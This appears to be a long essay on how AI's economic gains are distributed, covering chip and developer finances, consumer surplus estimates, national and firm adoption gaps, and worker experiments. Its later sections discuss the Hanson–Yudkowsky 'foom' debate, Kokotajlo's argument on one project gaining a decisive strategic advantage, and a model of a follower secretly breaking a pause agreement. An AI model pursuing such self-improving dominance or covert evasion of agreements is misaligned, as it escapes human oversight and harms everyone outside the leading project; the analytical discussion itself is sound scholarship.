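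The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, has warned that AI could widen the gap again. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that the 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a country can rent computing from abroad. Skilled staff and data in local languages, which many of these countries also lack, are harder to import.

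### Whether power goes to the country that spreads a technology most widely

Comin and Mestieri compare rich countries with poor ones, but how intensively countries use a technology may also determine which rich country leads. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a great power overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than they do, whether or not it invented the technology.

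Ding mainly argues against the leading-sector account, in which a country rises by dominating innovation in a new, fast-growing industry and keeping most of the profits. Ding's own account emphasises different things from this one in each historical case.

| Period | Country that dominated a leading sector | What Ding considers more important | Country that led in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
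| First Industrial Revolution | Britain, in textiles and steam engines | Machinery spreading across British industry | Britain |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany, in chemicals | American machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
| Third Industrial Revolution | Japan, in consumer electronics | Wider use of computers in America | United States |

Ding attributes the differences in diffusion mainly to training. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to their own industry, not just a few brilliant inventors. In industrial Britain, mechanics' institutes taught evening classes, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Germany made more of the famous discoveries in chemistry, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. In the late 20th century, American universities produced many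 computer science graduates, and American service industries adopted computers faster than Japan's did.

Both theories predict Britain's rise, so it does little to show which is right. Germany and Japan are better tests, since each dominated important new industries without taking the overall lead. But they are weaker evidence that it doesn't matter who invents a technology, because in two of the three periods the country that spread the technology most widely was also one of its main inventors. British engineers developed the steam engine, and Americans did much of the early work on computers. America's use of machine tools, many of which British engineers had pioneered, is the clearest case of a country gaining more than the inventor.

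Bloom and colleagues found that American multinationals got more out of the same computers than firms in Europe did, which gives Ding's third case some independent support. However, they did not compare the multinationals with firms in Japan, and they credited management, not the supply of engineers.

Ding does not present diffusion as a full explanation of national power. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding describes the question about Britain as a narrow one about how technology drove its rise, if it did.

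Kang offers a much simpler explanation, that Japan never overtook the United States because it had far fewer people. With about half of America's population, Japan would have needed twice America's output per head to match its total output. Ding replies that Japan came close enough to be a serious challenger, since in the early 1990s its GDP per head peaked at around 85% of America's and its total GDP reached 71%. These two figures can't use the same prices, because half the people each producing 85% as much would give a little over 40% of America's total. The 71% probably reflects an unusually strong yen. So population is enough to explain why Japan did not become the largest economy, and Ding's theory only has to explain why Japan did not match American productivity.

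Even there, it is not the only explanation. Kang blames Japan's later stagnation on its reluctance to reform, and calculates that if Japan had grown by 3% a year after 1990, its economy would have been almost as large as China's by 2019.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, in the same set of reviews, praise Ding for studying a case in which the expected overtaking did not happen and for testing his argument on a wider group of countries. They object that he does not specify in advance which training systems will work. He counts evening classes in one century and computer science degrees in another, so he risks calling a system effective only because diffusion followed. Ding accepts that the form of training has varied but says its function has always been to widen the pool of engineers. This makes the theory hard to refute unless someone measures the supply of engineers before the outcome is known.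 Wei and Solingen also ask whether diffusion can depend so heavily on domestic institutions when firms rely on foreign suppliers and standards, and whether ambitious states spread technology because they already want power.

Drezner doubts that the theory can guide policy. Governments may not recognise a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy, and the benefits can take decades to appear, long after the politicians who paid for the technology have left office. Ding answers that patent data can help identify such technologies earlier, by showing how many fields use an invention's vocabulary. The historian Victor Seow adds that states may misjudge how far a technology has spread, because systems that look complete in official figures are often uneven or badly maintained.

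Ding applies the theory to AI and concludes that the United States is better placed than China, because its AI engineers are more widely spread through the economy. Kang is less sure, because China has four times America's population and could match American output with a quarter of the output per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China, with a GDP of around 65% of America's, is still further behind than Japan was at its peak. That comparison uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower cost of living, the Chinese economy is already larger than America's, although its output per head is still far lower.

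## What AI has done so far for its makers, its heavy users and everyone else

By late 2026, AI's users had gained a great deal from it, the main supplier of AI chips was making enormous profits, and the two largest specialist developers were still losing money. Frequent users, richer countries and larger firms had gained the most or adopted AI the fastest. Whether their lead over everyone else was still growing depends on which groups are compared and, for countries, on how the gap is measured.

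### Who has made money from AI

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop AI models, had much less revenue and no operating profit (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

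| | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | net profit of $65.3 billion |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | operating loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion, apparently before adjustments. The table also leaves out Google, whose AI earnings are part of a much larger business.

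These differences are small beside the gap between Nvidia and the developers. Nvidia's profit was more than twice the two developers' combined revenue. This fits Teece's account of complementary assets well, because every developer needs advanced chips, few companies can supply them, and the developers bid against each other. Nvidia therefore kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after paying the direct costs of its products. The developers' customers can switch more easily, and OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter partly because it cut prices aggressively.

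Nvidia's customers mostly buy chips to use for several years, so its profits partly reflect what those customers expect AI to earn in the future. If those expectations prove too high, Nvidia will keep the money and the buyers or their investors will bear the loss.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet earned an innovator's profit as Nordhaus defines it. OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic had made an operating profit but returned to a loss after its costs jumped, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Much of the companies' spending pays for research and future models, so their losses do not prove that they charge customers less than it costs to serve them.

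Investors expect large profits later. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At Nordhaus's rates (a 10% discount rate and 3% growth), that valuation implies profits of about $105 billion a year, starting immediately. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. If it kept 2.2% of the value it created, the historical average, it would have to create nearly $5 trillion of value a year to earn $105 billion. Investors must therefore expect Anthropic to keep a much larger share than that or to create an extraordinary amount of value, unless they are overestimating future profits as investors did in the late 1990s.

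Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that a few companies will keep dominating AI because better models need ever more computing power, data and money. On this view, high revenue per employee at AI companies reflects their power to charge for access more than any clear increase in output. The argument is strong for chips but weaker for any one developer. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the market can stay concentrated while its leader changes, as happened in computing.

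### What users would want in return for giving up AI

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures are a poor measure of what chatbots are worth to them. Economists have instead asked users how much money they would want to give them up. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an early estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans received $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, when OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from it in the United States.

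*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page of the same name gives $183 billion for July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase came from new users.

For the March estimate, the researchers asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

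share who would keep AI = 1 / (1 + (p / m)^b)

Here p is the offer, m is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and b determines how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The median was $11.48 a month. The area under the curve up to $500 gives the mean, $124.50. Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion.

The large gap between the mean and the median implies that a minority of users receive most of the surplus. Setting b to about 0.41 reproduces both published figures. On that curve, 29% of users value AI at more than $100 a month, and they receive about 92% of the total surplus. More than a quarter would give up AI for a month for $1. Frequency of use was the survey's best predictor of how much people valued AI. The median value was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. A college degree had no clear relationship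 with value and income had only a weak one, so the heavy users who gain most are not simply the rich.

The total also depends heavily on the $500 limit. The next table applies the same curve with other limits.

| Highest monthly value counted | Mean per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $90 billion |
| $500 (used in the study) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $200 | $280 billion |

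When b is below 1, the total grows without bound as the limit rises, so any figure from the survey depends on the limit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500. But the curve that matches their published figures implies that about 17% would refuse, so the curve may overstate the highest values.

Nobody in the survey had to go through with the deal, so respondents had little reason to answer carefully. If 5% of them would refuse any offer without thinking about it, they alone would add $25 to the mean. People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low, because losing AI for a year might hurt more than 12 times as much as losing it for a month, and respondents may forget the AI inside search engines and other services.

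It seems safe to conclude that consumers got most of the value from consumer chatbots, at least in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue that year, about an eighth of the American surplus in July 2025. Even the $90 billion in the table's top row is about six times that revenue.

The same ratio is not a reliable guide to late 2026, because developers now sell a great deal to businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in a single quarter, and nobody has a comparable estimate of what their business customers gained. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year while American consumer surplus rose by 58%, so makers are probably collecting a larger share of the total gains than they did in 2024.

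A company with competitors could not charge users close to the full surplus. Someone who would want $100 to live without any chatbot for a month might switch from one to another to save $10. The survey asked about giving up every AI tool at once, but respondents used 2.6 on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI.

### Falling prices and models that anyone can download

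The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test of AI has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. That is a fall of 92% a year, compared with 28% for graphics processors in their best period. The cost fell much faster than average on one PhD-level science test, where scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

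Lower prices may not reduce developers' profit margins, because better chips and methods also reduce their costs. Late adopters can now buy what early adopters had for a small fraction of the original price. A school that could not afford the best model of 2025 can probably afford its equivalent in 2026, and gains from it in absolute terms. The same price cut helps a trading firm much less if its rivals have the newest model, because the firm needs to make better predictions than they do.

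Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, also limit what developers can charge. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average since 2023. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. By comparison, Nordhaus assumed that an innovator's profits decay at 20% a year, which would leave it with half of its initial margin after three and a half years.

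Even if competitors catch up within a few months, a developer that keeps releasing better models still has something to sell, like the North in Krugman's trade model. It quickly loses its advantage in each capability, but customers may keep paying for the newest model.

Open-weight models are probably further behind the leading models than test results indicate. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released or offer only to selected customers. An open-weight model three months behind the best public model may be much further behind the best one in existence.

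Free models have spread furthest where American services are expensive or unavailable. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which offers a free chatbot and open-weight models, had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this partly to the lack of subscription fees and partly to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei.

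### Whether poorer countries are falling behind in using AI

Microsoft also estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI in each country. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives the figures for early 2026, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest data, gives those for the second quarter. The Global North is broadly the group of richer countries, and the Global South the group of poorer ones.

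| | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide and says that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South in late 2025. Both statements are true in percentage points. Relative to each group's starting level, use grew by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South, so the ratio between them barely changed.

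The gap looks worse when measured in time. In the second quarter of 2026, the South had still not reached the North's early 2025 level. At the past year's pace, it would need about two more years to get there, which implies a lag of a little over three years. That is similar to the adoption lag that Comin and Mestieri's trend gives for technologies invented in 1983, but it would matter more for a technology that improves as quickly as AI.

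The ratio must eventually fall if use keeps spreading, because use can't exceed 100% in any country. Use in the United Arab Emirates, the highest of any country, was 70.1% in both the first and second quarters of 2026. One quarter without growth is weak evidence of a ceiling, but if use in the leading countries does level off, the countries behind them will catch up on this measure even without growing faster than they do now.

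Microsoft builds these estimates from anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The adjustments matter most where people rely on phones that do not run Microsoft software. This is common in poorer countries, so the estimates for the South are probably less certain. The change from half-yearly to quarterly figures may also affect comparisons over time, since a shorter period includes fewer occasional users.

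AI use in some places is very low, well below the regional average. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption at over half the population in some countries but probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Microsoft counts someone who asks one question in a quarter the same as someone who uses AI all day. An index from Anthropic is closer to a measure of intensity. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and calculated for each country

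index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

A country whose people use Claude exactly as much as the world average scores 1.

| Country | Index, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much per person as India did. That gap is far larger than the 1.75 ratio between North and South in Microsoft's data, partly because it compares individual countries at the extremes and covers only one company's product. The index also counts conversations instead of people, and Comin and Mestieri's history gives good reason to expect wider gaps in intensity of use than in adoption. Appel and colleagues found that the index correlates strongly with income. They warn that AI could reverse the recent convergence of incomes if heavier use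 brings larger productivity gains.

The United States develops most of the leading models but ranked only 24th in Microsoft's ranking at the end of 2025 and 21st in the first half of 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, 33% of working-age Americans used AI. Small, rich and highly connected countries such as Singapore (64%) were far ahead. Ding expects power to go to the country that spreads a technology most widely, so on his theory this gap would be a concern for Americans. However, he is mainly concerned with engineers who apply AI across industries, and Microsoft's figure counts a student who asks for help with an essay the same as one of those engineers.

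South Korea had the largest recent rise in the share of people using AI, from 26% in early 2025 to 41% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures and models that became much better at Korean, which it says mattered most for everyday use. On a test based on the country's university entrance exam, OpenAI's models improved from a score of 16 with GPT-3.5 to 75 with GPT-4o and 100 with GPT-5. An American company's progress thus helped South Korea overtake the United States in the share of people using AI.

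### Which companies adopted AI first, and whether others can catch up

Among American public companies, those that were already large and valuable have been the most likely to buy ChatGPT for their staff. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found this by matching customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, to company accounts. The researchers are OpenAI employees and paid contractors, so they had better records than surveys can provide, but also an interest in the results.

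| Median for 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |

Size also mattered within industries, where firms in the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest. Years earlier, adopters had also spent more per employee on research and on overheads such as administration, marketing and training. Chatterji and colleagues treat this spending as a sign of complementary assets, although the link with overheads was weaker and no longer statistically significant when they left out technology firms and others that do a lot of research.

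Among firms that had adopted ChatGPT, larger ones used it less per employee than smaller ones. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold overall and about fourfold at organisations that had already adopted it by June.

The study measured the adopters' characteristics before adoption, so it does not show that AI made them larger or more productive. The comparison group also contains firms that use a rival's AI. If those firms are large and productive too, the real difference between users and non-users is greater than the one in the table. The study covers public companies, which are much larger than most businesses, so the results are of little use for comparing a small shop with a medium-sized manufacturer.

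The computing boom began similarly, with the best firms adopting first and then pulling further ahead. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggests that AI's effect on concentration may instead reverse as AI spreads. In the paper's model, firms must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, so only the most productive firms, which are also the largest, adopt it at first. As AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it expand, which raises concentration, but smaller firms also start to adopt it and win customers back.

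The second effect can offset the first. Suppose a large firm sells 50, medium-sized firms together sell 30, small firms together sell 20, and AI adds 20% to the sales of any firm that uses it. If only the large firm adopts AI, its share of the market rises from 50% to 54.5%. When the medium-sized firms follow, its share falls to 51.7%. Once the small firms adopt AI too, its share returns to 50%, so every firm has an absolute gain of 20% but the large firm no longer has a relative gain.

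In the full model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put the American adoption rate at about 18% and conclude that concentration should now fall. But the version they fitted to American data has an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak. Survey estimates of the true rate also vary widely, with some above 70%. The finding that concentration peaks is therefore more dependable than the claim that the United States has passed the peak.

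Data on American industries give the model some support. Between 2010 and 2018, industries where AI-related job advertisements grew faster became more concentrated. A rise in the share of such advertisements that was one standard deviation larger was associated with an increase of 8 percentage points in the top firm's share of sales. Between 2019 and 2025, the relationship almost disappeared. These are correlations, and something else may have changed between the two periods.

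Profit margins might not fall even if concentration does. In the model, when AI becomes cheaper, firms that use it cut their costs by more than their prices, so the average markup keeps rising. In the industry data, faster growth in AI jobs went with rising markups in both periods. Customers may therefore get less of the gain than a fall in the largest firms' market share would suggest.

The model's biggest omission is the time firms take to learn, reorganise and build new systems, because it compares only finished states of the economy. In a version where firms can train AI on their own data, concentration still rises and then falls. But if large firms keep finding new uses for AI that have high fixed costs, as they did for computing, each wave of new uses could raise concentration again before smaller firms catch up.

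### Why novices gain most from AI in some jobs and experts in others

In several early experiments, AI helped weaker workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most skilled gained little. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked well, so it gave beginners some of what the best agents already knew.

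Noy and Zhang (2023) found a similar pattern when they gave professionals short writing tasks such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and produced better work, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

The results were different for running a business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could consult by text message. The adviser had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment improved their results by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off.

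The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so neither access nor skill at writing prompts explains the difference. They chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. An adviser can list ten plausible ways to raise sales, but cutting prices may ruin one shop and save another. A support agent's task is much narrower. The right answer to a customer's problem is often the same whoever gives it, and the agent soon finds out whether it worked.

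In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants and found that the effect of using GPT-4 depended on both the consultant and the task. On tasks GPT-4 could do well, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants who had scored below average without AI improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%. On another task, the correct answer depended on a detail in interview notes that contradicted the spreadsheet, and GPT-4 tended to miss it. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get that task right than those without it.

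AI thus tends to narrow the gap between workers when it can supply a good answer they can use unchanged. It can widen the gap when someone must choose between answers or spot a bad one, because people who already have good judgement lose less from the AI's mistakes and gain more from its good ideas. The Kenyan study is the most relevant of these to competition between firms, because it is the only one that measured the success of a whole business. However, its estimates for each group are less certain than its finding that the groups differed.

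All four experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, which should help people who cannot spot mistakes themselves. But better models can also take over whole projects, so their users mainly decide which projects are worth doing. That may favour people with good judgement even more.

Higher output does not guarantee higher pay, either, since the savings may go to employers or customers. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average ChatGPT user at the same firm, so beginners are heavy users. But we can't tell from message counts whether they or their employers get most of the benefit.

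## Whether an AI developer could use its own advances to leave the rest behind

AI companies can use their best models to write and test code, which might speed up the research that produces the next models. A small lead could then grow until no rival can close it. Whether that happens depends on how much the leader gains from using its advances privately and how quickly rivals get them anyway.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog in late 2008 about whether an AI developer could use its own advances to leave the rest behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

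### A company that keeps its best tools

In his first post, Hanson asked readers to judge the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool. People use tools to make better tools, and occasionally a group of tools improve one another unusually fast. UberTool has found such a group. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

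His next post tested the idea against a real laboratory, Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a set of rapidly improving tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used. Few people understood computers so well so early. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools do not seem to have made even his own team radically more productive.

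Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, and doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Good tools depend on thousands of small improvements. These usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools, and a firm that hides its tools loses that help.

Engelbart's case supports only part of this argument. It suggests that a small team cannot improve its tools very fast on its own. But he showed his work in public, so we can't tell from his case what a more successful team would have gained by keeping its work secret.

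Hanson also listed conditions that affect the best competitor's lead. The lead tends to be larger when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once helps a firm win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when firms can learn about each other's work, share standards or buy from each other, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. Yudkowsky added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why Engelbart failed, since a mouse makes an engineer slightly faster but doesn't change the engineer's brain. An AI that improves its own design, by contrast, gets better at making further improvements.

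Yudkowsky compares the feedback from AI improvements to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes an average of k more atoms to split. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. In 1942, physicists in Chicago raised k above 1 by pulling a control rod out another twelve inches. An AI project might likewise reach a point where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats whether this would happen in one project or across the whole economy as a separate question. If every improvement spread at once, all developers' AIs could improve rapidly together, and no developer would gain on the others.

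### Why the leading country is not far ahead

If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most should keep pulling ahead. Yudkowsky argued that this has not happened because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Before Columbus, little knowledge travelled between Europe and the Americas, and the Americas did fall far behind.

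Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to be more like an isolated civilisation, because its most valuable discoveries would be changes to its own design, which it need not share. People can use a computer mouse that someone else invented, but they cannot install a better algorithm in their own brains. He compares this with the split between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their genes and separated only a few million years ago, but chimpanzees could not join in when humans began to build on each other's ideas.

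Hanson drew a different lesson from the same example. Early humans could not pass their advantage on to chimpanzees because species cannot easily exchange useful genes. But people can imitate and talk to each other, which has limited how much the first to innovate gain relative to others. Hanson asked why, in a world with several AIs, one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the rest, and why it would not trade them.

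Yudkowsky's answer explains why AI might leave humans behind better than it explains why one AI developer would leave another behind. The rival developer has an AI too, and if the two systems have similar designs, an improvement to one may work in the other. His point about motives is stronger, since developers who expect a single great prize for being first have less reason to share ideas than Engelbart had to share his with fellow scientists.

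A leader might stay ahead even while selling all its discoveries. This could happen if one large project makes more discoveries than several small ones of the same total size, for example because separate projects repeat each other's work.

By 2011, Hanson had narrowed the dispute to the size of future discoveries. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, posted on Overcoming Bias after a live debate, he describes how a team might find one very powerful insight into thinking in general, use it to find the next, and continue until it could outcompete the rest of the world. But he thinks such insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and most successes in AI had come from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

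The AI of 2026 fits Hanson's description fairly well, since it relies on enormous amounts of data and computing. But this supports his conclusion less than it might seem to, because a rival can't acquire a data centre overnight the way it can a leaked idea. Secrets are also worth more to a larger developer, just as software was worth more to larger retailers. In Yudkowsky's example, a $1 million innovation that improves everything a company does by 1% is worth the price to a $1 billion company but not to a $10 million one.

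### When a lead of months could be worth decades

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an influential argument that AI progress will be gradual. Many groups are trying to build powerful AI, so he expects that before anyone builds a system that transforms the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse version. In a 2018 essay, he argued that world output would probably double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, so this is gradual only compared with a sudden leap. But if he is right, when one developer builds the most powerful system, its rivals and the rest of the economy will already be using systems almost as good.

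People who cite Christiano often add that no single project is likely to invent more than the rest of the world combined. They expect trade and theft to spread a project's discoveries, and coalitions to form against any project that gets ahead. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. Kokotajlo put the chance at 30% or more, even if Christiano was right to expect something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

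Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the past 300 years one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of change would take only 3 years to 0.3 years (less than four months), so a lead of that length might be decisive.

To get such a lead, a project would not have to invent more than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The other projects may have more secrets in total, but they can't use each other's. Kokotajlo also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would change little. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but still made its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

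In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified the argument's flaw, which is that faster public progress shortens a lead measured in time. Suppose public research gives everyone 90 new ideas a year, and the leader finds 10 more that it keeps secret. If the leader has 270 secret ideas, it is three years ahead, because a rival needs three years to gain that many from public research. If all research then runs ten times faster, public research supplies 900 ideas a year, and the same 270 secrets give a lead of less than four months. A three-year lead now requires 2,700 secrets, which the leader would need about 24 years to reach at its new rate of 100 a year.

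Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead in these conditions would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. In the discussion below the review, he wrote that the corrected argument came close to the opposite conclusion, because widely distributed progress makes a decisive lead unlikely.

The remaining argument depends on how much of the world's progress the leader makes. If the leader makes 10% of all discoveries and keeps them secret, as in the example, it adds 1.3 months to its lead each year. If it makes 30%, it adds about five months. Kokotajlo thinks that one company that starts with 30% of the relevant research would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could do the same.

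### How fast a lead grows and how fast it leaks away

The dispute comes down to a comparison of rates. In the catch-up model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower gains a points of capability a month from its own research and closes a share δ of the gap G through leaks, purchases and imitation. If the leader gains v points a month, its lead grows as long as

v − a > δG

At constant speeds, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. The paper also derives the time that the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped:

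catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The next table applies these formulas to invented numbers. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level.

| | v | a | δ | Gap | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 1 | 10% | 30 points | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| Leader twice as fast | 8 | 1 | 10% | 70 points | 8.8 months | 21 months |
| Both twice as fast | 8 | 2 | 10% | 60 points | 7.5 months | 14 months |
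| Leader keeps secrets better | 4 | 1 | 5% | 60 points | 15 months | 28 months |

When the leader doubles its speed, the gap in capability more than doubles, but the lag grows by only about five weeks. However fast the leader goes, the lag cannot settle above 1/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that leaks close each month. If δ is 10%, that limit is ten months. Halving δ doubles the lag, so a leader that wants to be further ahead in time gains more from secrecy than from speed.

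Part of Kokotajlo's original argument still holds if both sides' research speeds up but leaks do not become faster. The lag in months then stays the same, but the gap in capability grows because each month brings more progress. The retraction applies when most of the new progress is public.

The table also assumes that the leader's speed does not depend on its lead, but with a self-improving AI it would. Suppose two developers are otherwise equal, but each point of lead lets the leader advance by an extra r points a month. The gap G then changes by (r − δ)G each month, so the lead keeps growing if r is greater than δ and shrinks if r is smaller. Yudkowsky in effect expects a high r and a low δ for AI, and Hanson expects the reverse.

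### How long a rival needs to catch up

How quickly a follower catches up depends heavily on its computing power. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, because it makes more progress through its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes.

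The follower also catches up faster if it waits before it starts. Suppose both sides agree to pause and the follower secretly breaks the agreement. If it started when the pause began, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7, because both sides keep adding chips during the pause.

A follower that depends mostly on copying will struggle to overtake the leader, because it has nothing left to copy once it catches up. In the main scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed when both have the same capability. The leader could stay ahead indefinitely by using less than 1% of its computing power for research.

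These figures are sensitive to the AI Futures Project's judgements about the lag and the catch-up time. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, copying would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, and 58% if it were eight. The largest American developers all have vast computing power, so the 4.4-month case is probably a better guide to a race between them than the 12-month one.

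### Evidence from Google and Anthropic in 2026

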